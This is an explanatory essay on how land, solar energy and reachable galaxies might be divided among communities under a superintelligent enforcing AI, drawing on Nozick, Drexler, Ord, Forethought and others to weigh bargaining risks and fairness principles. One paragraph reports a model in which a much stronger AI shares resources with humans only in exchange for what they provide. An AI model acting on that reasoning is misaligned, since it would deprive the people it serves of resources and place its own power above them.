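# Dividing land, energy and space among communities under a superintelligent enforcer

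## The order to be enforced and the resources it would divide

Several proposals for the long-run future describe a world of many *communities*, self-governing groups that hold resources under a few common rules. Each community makes its own laws on religion, property, family life and technology, but no community may attack another or seize what it holds, and any member may leave. In the versions discussed here, a superintelligent AI, called the *enforcing AI*, upholds these common rules and leaves each community's internal life to that community.

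An AI can enforce a rule against seizure only once it is settled who holds what. A *share* is the part of the total land, energy or space resources that goes to a person or community. A *division rule* sets the size of the shares, for example equally per person or in proportion to existing wealth. The two texts that did most to shape the idea of such an order contain little about division rules, and their assumptions about land are quite different.

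### Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago

The older text is *A Framework for Utopia*, the closing chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick starts from how much people differ, and finds it incredible that one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball manager Casey Stengel. Even if one best society existed, he argues, nobody could work it out by thought alone. People would have to try out communities and leave the bad ones. He therefore describes utopia as a framework in which many groups attempt their own utopias and none may impose its vision on the rest. Within its borders, a community can be as strict as it likes. It may restrict books or compel equal sharing, and it need not let members stay if they opt out of the sharing.

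Nozick places a central authority above the communities. It stops communities from invading others and taking their people or assets, settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces the right to leave. He sets aside the problem of how to control an authority strong enough to do this. An enforcing AI would have the same role and raise the same problem.

The chapter opens with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. Land is never scarce there. Nozick then lists four ways in which the real world differs: people cannot create the companions they want, communities interfere with each other, moving and finding out about alternatives take resources, and some communities will keep their members ignorant. He does not list a shortage of land. Where land comes up, he treats title to it as already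 settled. A small community may regulate its land because its members own it jointly, and a private owner may regulate his premises as he chooses. An earlier footnote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* adds a condition for the founder of a private town, whose acquisition of the land must not violate the "Lockean proviso" (roughly, that taking something out of common use should not leave others worse off).

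So the framework needs a prior distribution of property, not an empty frontier. It then protects that distribution, because Nozick also holds that no nation or protective agency may compel redistribution from one community to another. A group that starts without land must find an owner willing to sell or give it some. Nozick leaves open what a person may take when leaving a community. The answer depends on who holds the shares. If communities hold them, a person might leave with nothing, but if individuals hold them, every departure reduces the resources left to the community.

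*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), describes a similar order through a story. A wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives, social-justice activists, free-market libertarians and people who want to lose weight each settle their own islands. A united government then bans war between the communities, stops pollution that crosses borders, and prevents communities from broadcasting to others that do not want to listen. It also teaches every child about the other islands and flies out anyone who asks to leave. The wizard could strike down warmongers himself but does not want to rule, which makes him the closest figure in either text to an enforcing AI.

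Alexander makes the abundance of land explicit. Dissatisfied people who gather enough support get a ship to "hitherto uninhabited lands", so they can start a new community without anyone else giving anything up. He concedes that the real world has no such frontier. He is also more willing than Nozick to correct unequal starting positions. In a passage on racial segregation, he suggests reparations for a community that begins with less, and taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones.

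The story depends heavily on its empty islands. On a full planet, people can use a right to leave only if another community will admit them, and in the archipelago only the capital promises to admit everyone. Even when people have somewhere to go, few leave. Alexander observes that Americans rarely move abroad, or even between states, for political reasons, because they don't want to leave their property, friends, family and jobs. Space is only partly like the empty islands that a full planet lacks.

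### Land, sunlight and galaxies

The resources to be divided are inhabited land on Earth, the energy and matter of the solar system, and the galaxies beyond our own. Dividing them equally among today's roughly 8.2 billion people gives a first sense of their scale, even for readers who reject equality as a rule.

Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or 1.8 hectares per person, roughly two and a half football pitches. That includes deserts and high mountains, and also Antarctica, without which the figure drops to about 1.6 hectares. Almost all of this land already has an owner or is claimed by a state. One place also does not replace another. No amount of Siberian forest, for example, would compensate someone who wants a hectare of Jerusalem. Equal areas are therefore not equal shares of what people care about, and better technology does not produce more of the disputed places.

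Sunlight is much easier to split. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts per person. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of primary energy; Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a survey of the physical limits on what a civilisation could reach, uses a figure of 1.2 × 10¹³. On either figure, one person's share would be more than two thousand times what all of humanity uses now, and about a quarter of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Watts are also nearly interchangeable, and the whole supply lies within light-hours of the Earth, so neighbours could check on each other.

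Collecting the energy takes matter, though, which is less uniform. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a future civilisation might surround the Sun with a swarm of mirrors and collectors made from Mercury. The first collectors would power the mining for the next ones, so the swarm would grow exponentially. On their assumptions, this would use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass mined in the last four. There is only one Mercury, and exponential growth favours whoever starts first. Collectors can also shade each other, and a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would leave the Earth dark. Keeping the Earth's daylight would take only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but the rules would have to reserve that share.

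The third stock is the *reachable universe*, often called the cosmic endowment. It consists of the galaxies that probes from Earth could still reach before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. Ord puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years and its contents at about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An equal share per person would be 2.4 galaxies, or between 120 billion and 12 trillion stars.

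The owner of such a share would be choosing how a distant place develops, with no prospect of bringing anything home. A civilisation travelling at the speed of light would need some 30 billion years to reach half of these galaxies, more than twice the present age of the universe. Only about 2 billion of them are close enough that a probe could arrive and still get a signal back to Earth. The owner could send something to the other nine-tenths but would never learn what became of it.

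### How firm the cosmic figures are

The figure of 2.4 galaxies is close to the maximum because it assumes travel at the speed of light. Ord calculated 17.5 billion galaxies and rounded up to reflect the uncertainty. Without the rounding, the share falls to 2.1, and slower probes would reduce it far more.

| Assumption | Galaxies | Equal share for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Light-speed travel (Ord) | 20 billion | 2.4 each |
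| Near enough for a signal to return (Ord) | 2 billion | 1 for every 4 people |
| Launch at 99% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | 1 for every 2 people |
| Launch at 80% (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | 1 for every 11 people |
| Launch at 50% (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | 1 for every 71 people |

The number of reachable galaxies falls by four-fifths when speed drops by one per cent, partly because the two figures rest on different counts. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, while Ord relies on a later estimate with more than twice as many per unit of volume. The rest of the difference comes from how the probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows them, so even one launched at 99% of light speed gets no farther than about 13 billion light years. Ord considers craft that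 keep up their speed, either by constant thrust or by stopping to relaunch along the way. At half the speed of light, such craft would reach half as far as light does and hence an eighth of the volume. That volume holds about 2.5 billion galaxies on his count, compared with 116 million in the last row of the table.

Estimates of the number of stars depend on all of this and on a guess about how many stars a galaxy holds. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, which matches 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. The essay *If the stars were given out today* applies the same 100 billion to Ord's 20 billion galaxies and gets 2 × 10²¹. Galaxies vary enormously in size, so a galaxy is a poor unit for a share. Better telescopes may also find many more small, faint galaxies, which would raise the number of galaxies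 in each share but lower their average size.

The physics raises more basic uncertainties. The limit on how many galaxies can be reached follows from the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord points out that the evidence fits this model but does not exclude its rivals. In some rival models expansion slows enough for probes to reach any number of galaxies, while in others it eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms. No one knows how much of the matter is usable, because about 98% of it is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which may have no use. The totals also don't account for the possibility that other civilisations already hold some of these resources.

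Even in the pessimistic cases, equal shares would be large. One seventy-first of an ordinary galaxy is more than a billion stars. If settlement never got beyond the Milky Way, which the essay on giving out the stars uses as its lower case, an equal share would be about a dozen stars. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued from quantities like these that abundance should make agreement easier. The number of claimants may be a weaker assumption than the amount of resources, since all these shares depend on a population of 8.2 billion. Under a *headcount rule*, which gives each community a share in proportion to its number of members, the shares would change with every birth.

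### What happens if nobody divides the stock

If cosmic expansion were the only concern, humanity could leave the question of how to divide the galaxies to much later generations. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, but Ord calculates that this is only one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume, and that losing 1% would take 50 million years.

Someone may set out for other galaxies before the question is settled. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the swarm around the Sun would need at most six hours of solar output to launch probes at every galaxy within range. The six-hour case sends two fusion-powered, 15-tonne probes to each galaxy at 80% of light speed. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine that builds whatever is needed on arrival. This machine is the most speculative part of the design. If it weighed 500 tonnes, their upper bound, the same launch would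 take 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

If the small payload is feasible, dividing sunlight equally would not stop one community from claiming the galaxies. In about five and a half years, a community of one million people could collect enough energy from its equal share of the Sun to send payloads to all 762 million galaxies. A rival that launched later at the same speed would not catch up. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to settle the universe as fast as possible, examines this kind of contest, including the case in which the competitor is another part of the same civilisation.

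Leaving the galaxies undivided therefore means adopting a first-come, first-served rule. Bargaining theory calls the result the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get if the talks failed. A group that expects to win the race has little reason to accept an equal share, and a group that expects to lose would be wise to seek a settlement before the race begins. The result could also be *lock-in*, a state that is practically impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a probe once it has outrun every signal sent after it.

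The parties could instead ban launches until they agree, which would leave the resources in space unclaimed and lose almost none of them, even over millions of years. But a ban is itself a common rule, and the enforcing AI would have to police every launch site in the solar system. Unlike in space, failed talks about land on Earth would not start a race, because the present owners would keep what they have.

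## Why abundance should make shares easier to agree on

A group that expects to win a race for the galaxies needs a reason to accept less than it could seize. Drexler offered one in a 2018 talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, and again in a short essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He argues that when resources are about to grow enormously, a peaceful settlement gives every party most of what it could hope for, while fighting for a larger share would add little and put that gain at risk.

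A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler's stricter term, *Paretotopia*, refers to futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. If one country took the whole solar system and left everyone else exactly as they are now, that would be a Pareto improvement in resources but not a Paretotopia, because everyone else would gain nothing.

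### From a fixed stock to a thousandfold expansion

The argument starts with two parties, A and B, who each hold half of one unit of resources. As long as the total stays the same, A can gain only what B loses.

If the stock grows by 50%, an even split gives each party 0.75, so both can gain. But if A takes 90% of the total, A gets 1.35 and B gets 0.15, less than a third of what B had before. B therefore has a strong reason to resist, and A still has a lot to gain by trying to take that much. Even a 50% expansion is large by the standards of ordinary planning, since the world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year.

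A 10% share matches B's original 0.5 units once the stock has grown fivefold. After a thousandfold expansion, it comes to 100 units, or 200 times what B started with. The amount of growth also determines whether B is worse off when A takes all the growth or when A takes 90% of the total. After 50% growth, B would be better off if A took all the growth, because B would at least keep its original 0.5. After thousandfold growth, B would be much better off if A took 90% of the total, since taking all the growth would leave B with 0.5 and A with 999.5.

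Drexler then turns from the quantity of resources to their *utility*, a measure of how much a party values them. He uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. An even split of the thousandfold stock gives A almost ten doublings, and taking 90% instead adds less than one more doubling.

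Finally, a party that tries to take nearly everything makes enemies that a more moderate party would not. The extra gain is small and the possible loss from conflict is large, so Drexler concludes that each party does best to aim for a division that looks at least reasonably fair to the others. Agreement is also easier because some desires can be satisfied completely, and because many information goods are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a discovery or a song leaves just as much for everyone else.

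He does not expect abundance to end all wars. He thinks competition for land underlies many conflicts over religion, ethnicity and old grievances, but that these conflicts would continue even if the competition disappeared.

### How much risk a grab can bear

Drexler presents the argument mostly in diagrams, but it is easier to test with numbers. Suppose two parties, A and B, each start with 0.5, and the total stock is about to grow *k*-fold. A can accept an even split and get 0.5*k*, or it can try to take 90%. If the attempt succeeds, A gets 0.9*k*. With probability *p* it fails, the expansion never happens, and both parties keep their 0.5.

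Measured from the starting point, the even split has a logarithmic utility of ln *k* and a successful grab has ln 1.8*k*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A failed grab has a utility of zero. So the grab pays only if

(1 − *p*) × ln 1.8*k* > ln *k*, which is the same as *p* < ln 1.8 ÷ ln 1.8*k*.

For a 1.5-fold expansion the limit is about 59%, so A should try the grab even if it is somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed. For a thousandfold expansion the limit drops to about 8%.

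The result depends heavily on what A wants. *Linear values* are aims for which twice the resources are twice as good, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. *Satiable values* are aims for which each additional unit of resources helps less than the last, such as personal comfort. Logarithmic utility is only mildly satiable, because it rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. A more strongly satiable party might have a utility of 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is its holdings as a multiple of what it started with. It would reach 90% of its maximum utility with ten times its starting holdings, and 99.9% with a thousand times.

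The table gives the highest chance of failure at which a grab is still worth attempting. The billionfold increase in energy in the last row comes from the essay *How to Make the Future Better*, which uses it as an example of what a country or company could gain by seizing unowned resources in the solar system.

| Expansion | Strongly satiable values | Logarithmic utility | Linear values |
|---|---|---|---|
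| 1.5-fold | 47% | 59% | 71% |
| 10-fold | 5% | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.04% | 8% | 44% |
| Billionfold | almost zero | 3% | 44% |

Abundance makes a grab irrational for a strongly satiable party at almost any risk of failure. For a party with linear values, the highest risk worth accepting never falls below four in nine, about 44%, however much the stock grows. Such a party is comparing nine-tenths of the stock, if the grab succeeds, with half of it for certain, and the size of the stock doesn't affect that comparison.

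Drexler also points out that a conflict could leave the parties worse off than before, and in the extreme case could cause global destruction. Suppose a failed grab also destroyed nine-tenths of what both parties started with. Under logarithmic utility, the limit would fall from 59% to 18% for a 1.5-fold expansion, but only from 8% to 6% for a thousandfold expansion, where losing the expansion already accounted for most of the loss. For linear values and a thousandfold expansion, the limit would stay at 44%.

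The argument looks stronger with only two parties. If a hundred communities each held one-hundredth of the stock, a community that took 90% would get ninety times its equal share. Under logarithmic utility, it should accept a failure risk of up to 39% for a thousandfold expansion. But it would also face ninety-nine opponents, which would make its grab more likely to fail. The calculation doesn't show which effect is greater.

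The limits also depend on how much expansion the parties expect. A government that expects 50% growth should use the first row of the table, even if the true figure is a thousandfold. Drexler sees this as a serious practical obstacle, because the technologies he considers realistic are not credible to policymakers. He therefore wants researchers and informal diplomats to draft agreements in advance, so that governments have something to turn to once AI is visibly transforming the economy. He expects that by then, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd.

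### The view from before the expansion

Under pure logarithmic utility, the gain from having 90% instead of 50% is always ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the stock is 1.5 units or a billion. But abundance raises the value of a deal, from 0.41 for a 1.5-fold expansion to 6.9 for a thousandfold one, so A has more to lose. This makes A less willing to grab the bigger share only because the attempt might fail. If A were certain to win, it would gain the same 0.59 by grabbing in a rich world as in a poor one.

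In a footnote, Drexler argues that logarithmic utility understates his case. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, this income either stays the same or doubles to $200,000. In the other, it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. The logarithmic model values both differences equally, but most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which someone views it.

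This could mean that people's values are more satiable than the logarithm implies, as in the first column of the table, and that a party would still care little about the bigger share after it became rich. But Drexler's explanation is about perspective, and it implies that a person who already receives $100 million a year may care a great deal about the second hundred million. An even split would then look most attractive before the expansion, and less so once the parties had got used to their new wealth.

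Drexler says that the parties must face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion, and that a series of small decisions is not equivalent. The calculation supports this. At 3.5% a year, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years, and a party with logarithmic utility considering only one of those years would find a grab worthwhile unless it was more than 94% likely to fail.

The other danger is that parties who agreed while poor will want to reopen the deal when they are rich. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives some support to this worry. It suggests that if people bargained now, some of them might get most of what they want from a modest amount of the goods whose value falls quickly as people get more of them. Once they were very rich, only the wants that are harder to satisfy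 would be left, and others could not meet those with so little. An early deal would therefore need something to hold the parties to it later, which is one of the jobs of an enforcing AI.

### Parties with little to fear from a fight

Drexler's argument depends on risk, so it is weakest where one party is much stronger than the rest. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and an AI bargaining over one unit of resources. If the talks fail, the AI gets what it could produce alone with all the resources, minus its losses from conflict. When those losses are zero, the AI loses nothing by walking away. Unless it cares about humans for their own sake, it gives them resources only in exchange for what they provide. The same reasoning applies to a human group with a large enough lead over the others, and having more resources to divide doesn't change this.

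As the stock grows, the giver's loss from sharing shrinks relative to the recipient's gain. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game in which one player alone decides whether to split a stock evenly or keep all of it, after reading how the other player would act in the same position. Utility is close to logarithmic, so with a stock of 60 units, the decider loses 0.68 in utility by sharing and the recipient gains 3.43. A player therefore still benefits overall if it shares with five others for each additional one that shares with it in return. With larger stocks, the decider's loss levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while the recipient's gain keeps rising. Glass had a language model apply nine written strategies to one another, and the most successful ones shared with cooperators but not with exploiters. But every player in this game sometimes decides and sometimes receives,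 whereas a group with a permanent lead would never need others to share with it.

Abundance could still help the weak if the strong care about them even slightly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. They argue that if a state were fantastically rich, whether it gave away 0.1% or 10% might not matter much, but whether it gave 0.1% or nothing could be crucial. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It would guarantee everyone a minimum share and leave the rest to the strong.

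Bostrom and colleagues also see a reason for potential winners to agree early, since nobody yet knows who they will be. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the stock or with 10%. Under logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 30%, so both should prefer an even split. This insurance is attractive because of diminishing returns, whatever the size of the stock, so a poor world with the same uncertainty would have the same reason to share. The opportunity disappears once one party knows it is ahead.

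Groups can have a reason to avoid fighting without having a reason to divide resources equally. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two fully informed states should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. A group with a 90% chance of winning could then expect about 90% of the resources without fighting.

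Abundance widens the range of splits that both sides should prefer to a failed negotiation. If failure would leave B with its original 0.5, B gains from any share above a third of a stock that has grown 1.5-fold, and from any share above 0.05% of one that has grown a thousandfold. After thousandfold growth, almost every division is a Pareto improvement, so the parties can easily agree that there should be a deal, but they have far more divisions to haggle over. They would still need some rule or bargaining formula to pick one.

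### Communities that can always use more

A community that wants to create as many happy lives as possible could fill any number of galaxies, so it would value nine hundred units almost twice as much as five hundred and would risk a lot to get them. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable one, one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between that best future and human extinction to a guarantee of many futures that most people would consider wonderful. In Drexler's model, a party with linear values would likewise prefer a 60% chance of a 90% share to a guaranteed half, because the gamble's expected share is 54%.

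Two communities with linear values for different ends also have little to gain from a compromise, as Forethought notes, unless some use of the same resources happens to serve both. (A community with linear values and one with satiable values are easier to please together, because they can exchange things that matter more to one than to the other.)

Linear values are unusual today, but Forethought gives two reasons they could spread. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to adopt them. Also, once very rich people had satisfied their other wants, they might turn to the ones that are hardest to satisfy. These could be selfish, such as wanting ever more shrines to themselves or wanting to collect galaxies.

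By Forethought's estimate, billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. So even vast wealth has not exhausted their private aims. This is weak evidence for linear values, though, because they may keep the money for influence or rank, or simply leave it invested.

Sharing may win out even if people's values are only slightly satiable, provided that they can read each other's intentions and each expects to be the weaker party some of the time. Glass varied how much half of the stock is worth compared with all of it. When half is worth half as much, as it is under linear utility, sharing creates no surplus, and the strategy of always taking everything makes up a quarter of the population in equilibrium. That strategy falls to 9% of the population when half is worth 51% as much, and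 to less than 0.1% when half is worth 55% as much.

### Years of life

Personal comfort is the standard example of a satiable good, but a long life may not be one. *AI 2040 Plan A* is a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue everyone receives claims to resources in space, and because people may sell these claims, the wealthy end up with far more than the rest. The lifespan objection, raised in response in July 2026, is that space resources are not just luxuries, because usable energy ultimately limits how long a mind can keep running. On this view, someone left with one galaxy could live only about a thousandth as long as someone who had bought a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived.

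If years of life have linear value, ordinary self-interest belongs in the last column of the table. But the amounts are so large that it is hard to believe most people value years this way. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it could be stored, one year of a person's equal share of the Sun's output could run one brain for two million billion years.

Suppose that an even split would give someone a billion years of life, that a successful grab would give them 1.8 billion, and that a failed grab would return them to an ordinary human lifespan. A person who valued years linearly should accept the grab even with a 40% chance of failure. Very few people would, which suggests that for most of us extra years do lose value, even if they never become worthless. Forethought is right that someone can coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, but on this scale that preference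 would lead to strange choices, such as accepting this gamble.

Even under logarithmic utility, though, the objection still counts against very unequal shares. The difference in utility between one galaxy and a thousand is ln 1,000, or 6.9, exactly as much as each party gains from an even split of a thousandfold expansion. Drexler's 90–10 example obscures this because B loses only 1.6 compared with an even split. His argument gives people a reason to accept moderate inequality in a rich future, but it is much less convincing when the gaps are as large as those between fortunes today.

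### Rank

A *positional good* is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others do. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Growth cannot increase the supply of such goods, because only one community can own the most galaxies, however rich the world becomes. Growth also cannot create more sacred and unique places, such as Jerusalem.

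The risk in the calculation would not deter a party that cared only about rank. If its grab fails, both sides are back at 0.5, as equal as they would have been after an even split. Since it loses nothing by failing, it should try at any odds.

Most people presumably care about both rank and their own holdings. Suppose A gives equal weight to the logarithm of its own holdings and the logarithm of the ratio of its holdings to B's. The highest chance of failure A would accept then falls from 87% for a 1.5-fold expansion to 29% for a thousandfold one. Drexler similarly claims only that a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem "to some degree".

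His main reply is that abundance could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. In the talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. This should reassure people who are afraid of losing their high rank and could otherwise block an agreement. But this prospect offers nothing to those who want to rise, or to two rivals who both want to be first. Another drawback is that keeping everyone's relative position means dividing the new resources in proportion to existing wealth. If the lifespan objection is correct, the starship owners would also far outlive everyone else.

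Drexler concedes that the desire for power over other people remains a problem. Bostrom and colleagues are a little more hopeful, because they think most people's desire for power can be satisfied. They argue that most of us would rather be sure of controlling our own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, not even our own. But the minority who would take that gamble are the most likely to try to seize power.

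### Fear of a stronger neighbour

Even communities that want nothing more for themselves may worry about what their neighbours could do with a larger share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and which remains powerful largely because of that land. In space, a country or company could expand much further without a war. If it seized the solar system's resources first, it could come to dominate all others without making them any poorer, so the change would be a Pareto improvement if only resources were counted.

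The same paper describes two ways such fears can start a war. In Thucydides' Trap, a leading power attacks a rising one while it still can. In a security dilemma, measures one side takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. For example, a state that expected its rival to develop effective missile defences might strike before they were ready.

Satiable values do not protect against this kind of reasoning. Suppose A believes that if it accepts an even split of a thousandfold expansion, there is a 20% chance that B will later take everything A has gained, and that a successful grab by A would remove this danger. Under logarithmic utility, the highest chance of failure A should accept when attempting a grab rises from 8% to 26%. For the strongly satiable party, it rises from 0.04% to 20%, so almost all the benefit of abundance disappears.

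Drexler's answer is *defensive stability*, a situation in which each party can protect itself however much the others own. He argues that defences would offer a way out of the arms race if they were effective and could not be used for attack. But others can rarely tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* paraphrases Drexler's view that better verification could distinguish the two. A few weeks before his essay on Paretotopia, Drexler published another in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, on structured transparency, which would let parties check particular facts about each other without exposing everything else.

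If defensive stability is achievable, it would ease the fear of invasion more than abundance could. Drexler thinks it is achievable, but he leaves a full examination for later and acknowledges that the hope of Paretotopia depends on it. Defensive stability would not protect against every kind of threat. Forethought imagines someone who extorts resources from a neighbour by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. The threat works because the neighbour cares about the animals, and defences around the neighbour's own territory would not stop it.

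Strong defences also weaken another part of Drexler's argument. Abundance discourages a party from seizing more only if the attempt might fail, and strong defences protect whatever a party holds, including what it has just seized. Nobody defends an unclaimed asteroid or galaxy, so the first party to arrive could take it at little risk and then defend it securely.

An enforcing AI could create the missing risk if it were in place before the expansion began. Suppose it caught some grabs and stripped the offender of everything it had gained from the expansion. For a thousandfold expansion, catching one grab in ten would deter a party with logarithmic utility that had no fear of its neighbours, and catching about half would deter one with linear values. The penalty would work even on a community that cared only about rank, because the offender would drop to the bottom while the other communities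 kept their gains. A war that ruined both sides would instead leave them equal.

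## Equality, need, occupation and wealth as grounds for a share

Before an enforcing AI can punish communities for taking more than their share, the communities have to agree on a rule for dividing resources, and each needs a reason to accept it. Most of the reasons people give appeal to one of six grounds: first occupation, equality between persons, need, equality between communities, existing wealth and desert.

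### Three communities and 20 billion galaxies

Suppose only three communities claim the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate. A monastery has 1,000 members with $50,000 each, a city has 10 million residents with $1 million each, and a federation has 1 billion citizens with $20,000 each. Together they own about $30 trillion, including the monastery's $50 million. The table gives each community's share, with the number of galaxies per member in brackets.

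| Division rule | Monastery | City | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per community | 33% (6.7 million) | 33% (667) | 33% (6.7) |
| Equal per person | 0.0001% (20) | 1% (20) | 99% (20) |
| By existing wealth | 0.0002% (33) | 33% (667) | 67% (13) |

The communities can't settle the matter by voting, because the division of the galaxies would depend on how they counted the votes. If each community had one vote, equal shares per person would lose two to one to either of the other rules, since the monks and the city residents both do better under those rules. If each person had one vote, the federation's citizens would have enough votes to pass equal shares per person.

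Need, first occupation and desert are missing from the table because populations and bank balances don't determine what they would give each community.

### First occupation

Without an agreed rule, the galaxies go to whoever reaches them first. The best-known defence of owning something by taking it first is in the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke believed that God gave the earth to humanity in common, but that people had to take parts of it for themselves to live, and would have starved if they had waited for everyone's consent. He argued that people own their bodies and labour, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes their labour with what was common and comes to own the acorns or the field. But the taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, which is the original Lockean proviso, and may not take more than they can use before it spoils.

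Locke thought that these limits kept holdings small, since one person's labour could subdue only a little land. In his account, that changed when people agreed to use money, which they could pile up because it doesn't rot. Self-copying probes would loosen the limits much further, because one small machine could subdue a whole galaxy. Under Locke's rule against spoilage, if the grass on an enclosed field rots, anyone else may take the field. Starlight that nobody collects is lost for good, so by the same reasoning a community that left its galaxies wild would forfeit them.

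Nozick doubted Locke's claim that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I lose the juice without gaining the sea. Even if labour makes a thing more valuable, it is unclear why the labourer should get the whole thing and not just the added value.

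If the stock is finite, as the reachable universe appears to be, the proviso gives no one a right to take anything permanently. If Z is the first person who finds nothing left to take, then Y, the last person to take something, left Z without enough and as good, so Y's taking was illegitimate. But then X, who took just before Y, used up the last permissible opportunity and wronged Y. The same reasoning makes every earlier taking illegitimate, back to A's.

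Nozick avoids the difficulty by weakening Locke's proviso. A taking can harm others by ending their chance to take something themselves or their free use of the thing taken. He counts only the loss of use, lets the taker compensate for it, and adds that private property makes most people better off. He compares the result with a world where nobody appropriates anything. That world is so poor that he expects violations only in catastrophes, such as when one person owns the last water hole in a desert.

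On this reading, the city could take every galaxy without wronging the monks, who weren't using any. But Nozick's discussion of discoveries suggests a time limit. Someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it doesn't make others worse off at first, because they wouldn't have found it. The chance that they would have found it grows with time, so Nozick suggests limiting how long the finder's rights last, much as patents expire. If the federation would have launched its probes a month after the city, the city's exclusive title should presumably lapse after about a month.

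Lead times could easily be that short. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest launch needs at most six hours of the Sun's output. If each person controlled an equal share of the sunlight, the federation would need just over six hours to collect that energy, the city 25 days and the monastery about 700 years, so first occupation would favour larger communities. If sunlight were divided by wealth, the city could collect the same energy in 18 hours. The result would depend little on anyone's labour in either case.

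A more practical defence of first occupation treats property as an incentive. Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, thinks Locke's argument cannot justify property in space. He considers another argument, that humanity has a duty to survive, which will eventually require settling other worlds, and that private investors will pay for the early steps only if they can own what they find. Milligan accepts the duty but thinks other duties can outweigh it, so it gives only a modest reason to recognise property in small bodies such as asteroids. The argument also assumes that people need an incentive to leave home, whereas the danger is that too many will want to go once a community can reach every galaxy using the energy the Sun emits in hours or weeks.

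*Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* describes a view of first occupation, held by some libertarians, in which anyone may take natural resources without permission but must compensate those left with less than their fair portion. If a fair portion is an equal part of the resources' value, the city could keep what it took first but would owe the value above its equal part to those left with less.

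### Equal shares per person

The usual argument for equality is that nobody made what is to be divided. Mathias Risse, in *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration*, points out that no one has done more than anyone else to create the planet. He concludes that people are equally entitled to its resources, to the extent that they are entitled to them at all. The same reasoning applies to the galaxies, since nobody made those either.

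Hillel Steiner's *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (2009) derives a stricter kind of equality from libertarian premises. Everything people make consists ultimately of natural materials, so the title to a made thing can be no better than the title to its materials. Steiner takes "enough and as good" to mean that once people have appropriated everything, each person is entitled to an equal portion of its value. Owners would pay the value of the natural resources they hold into a global fund, and everyone would draw the same amount from it. He regards these payments as redress, because anyone who keeps more than an equal portion forcibly excludes others from things they would otherwise have been free to use.

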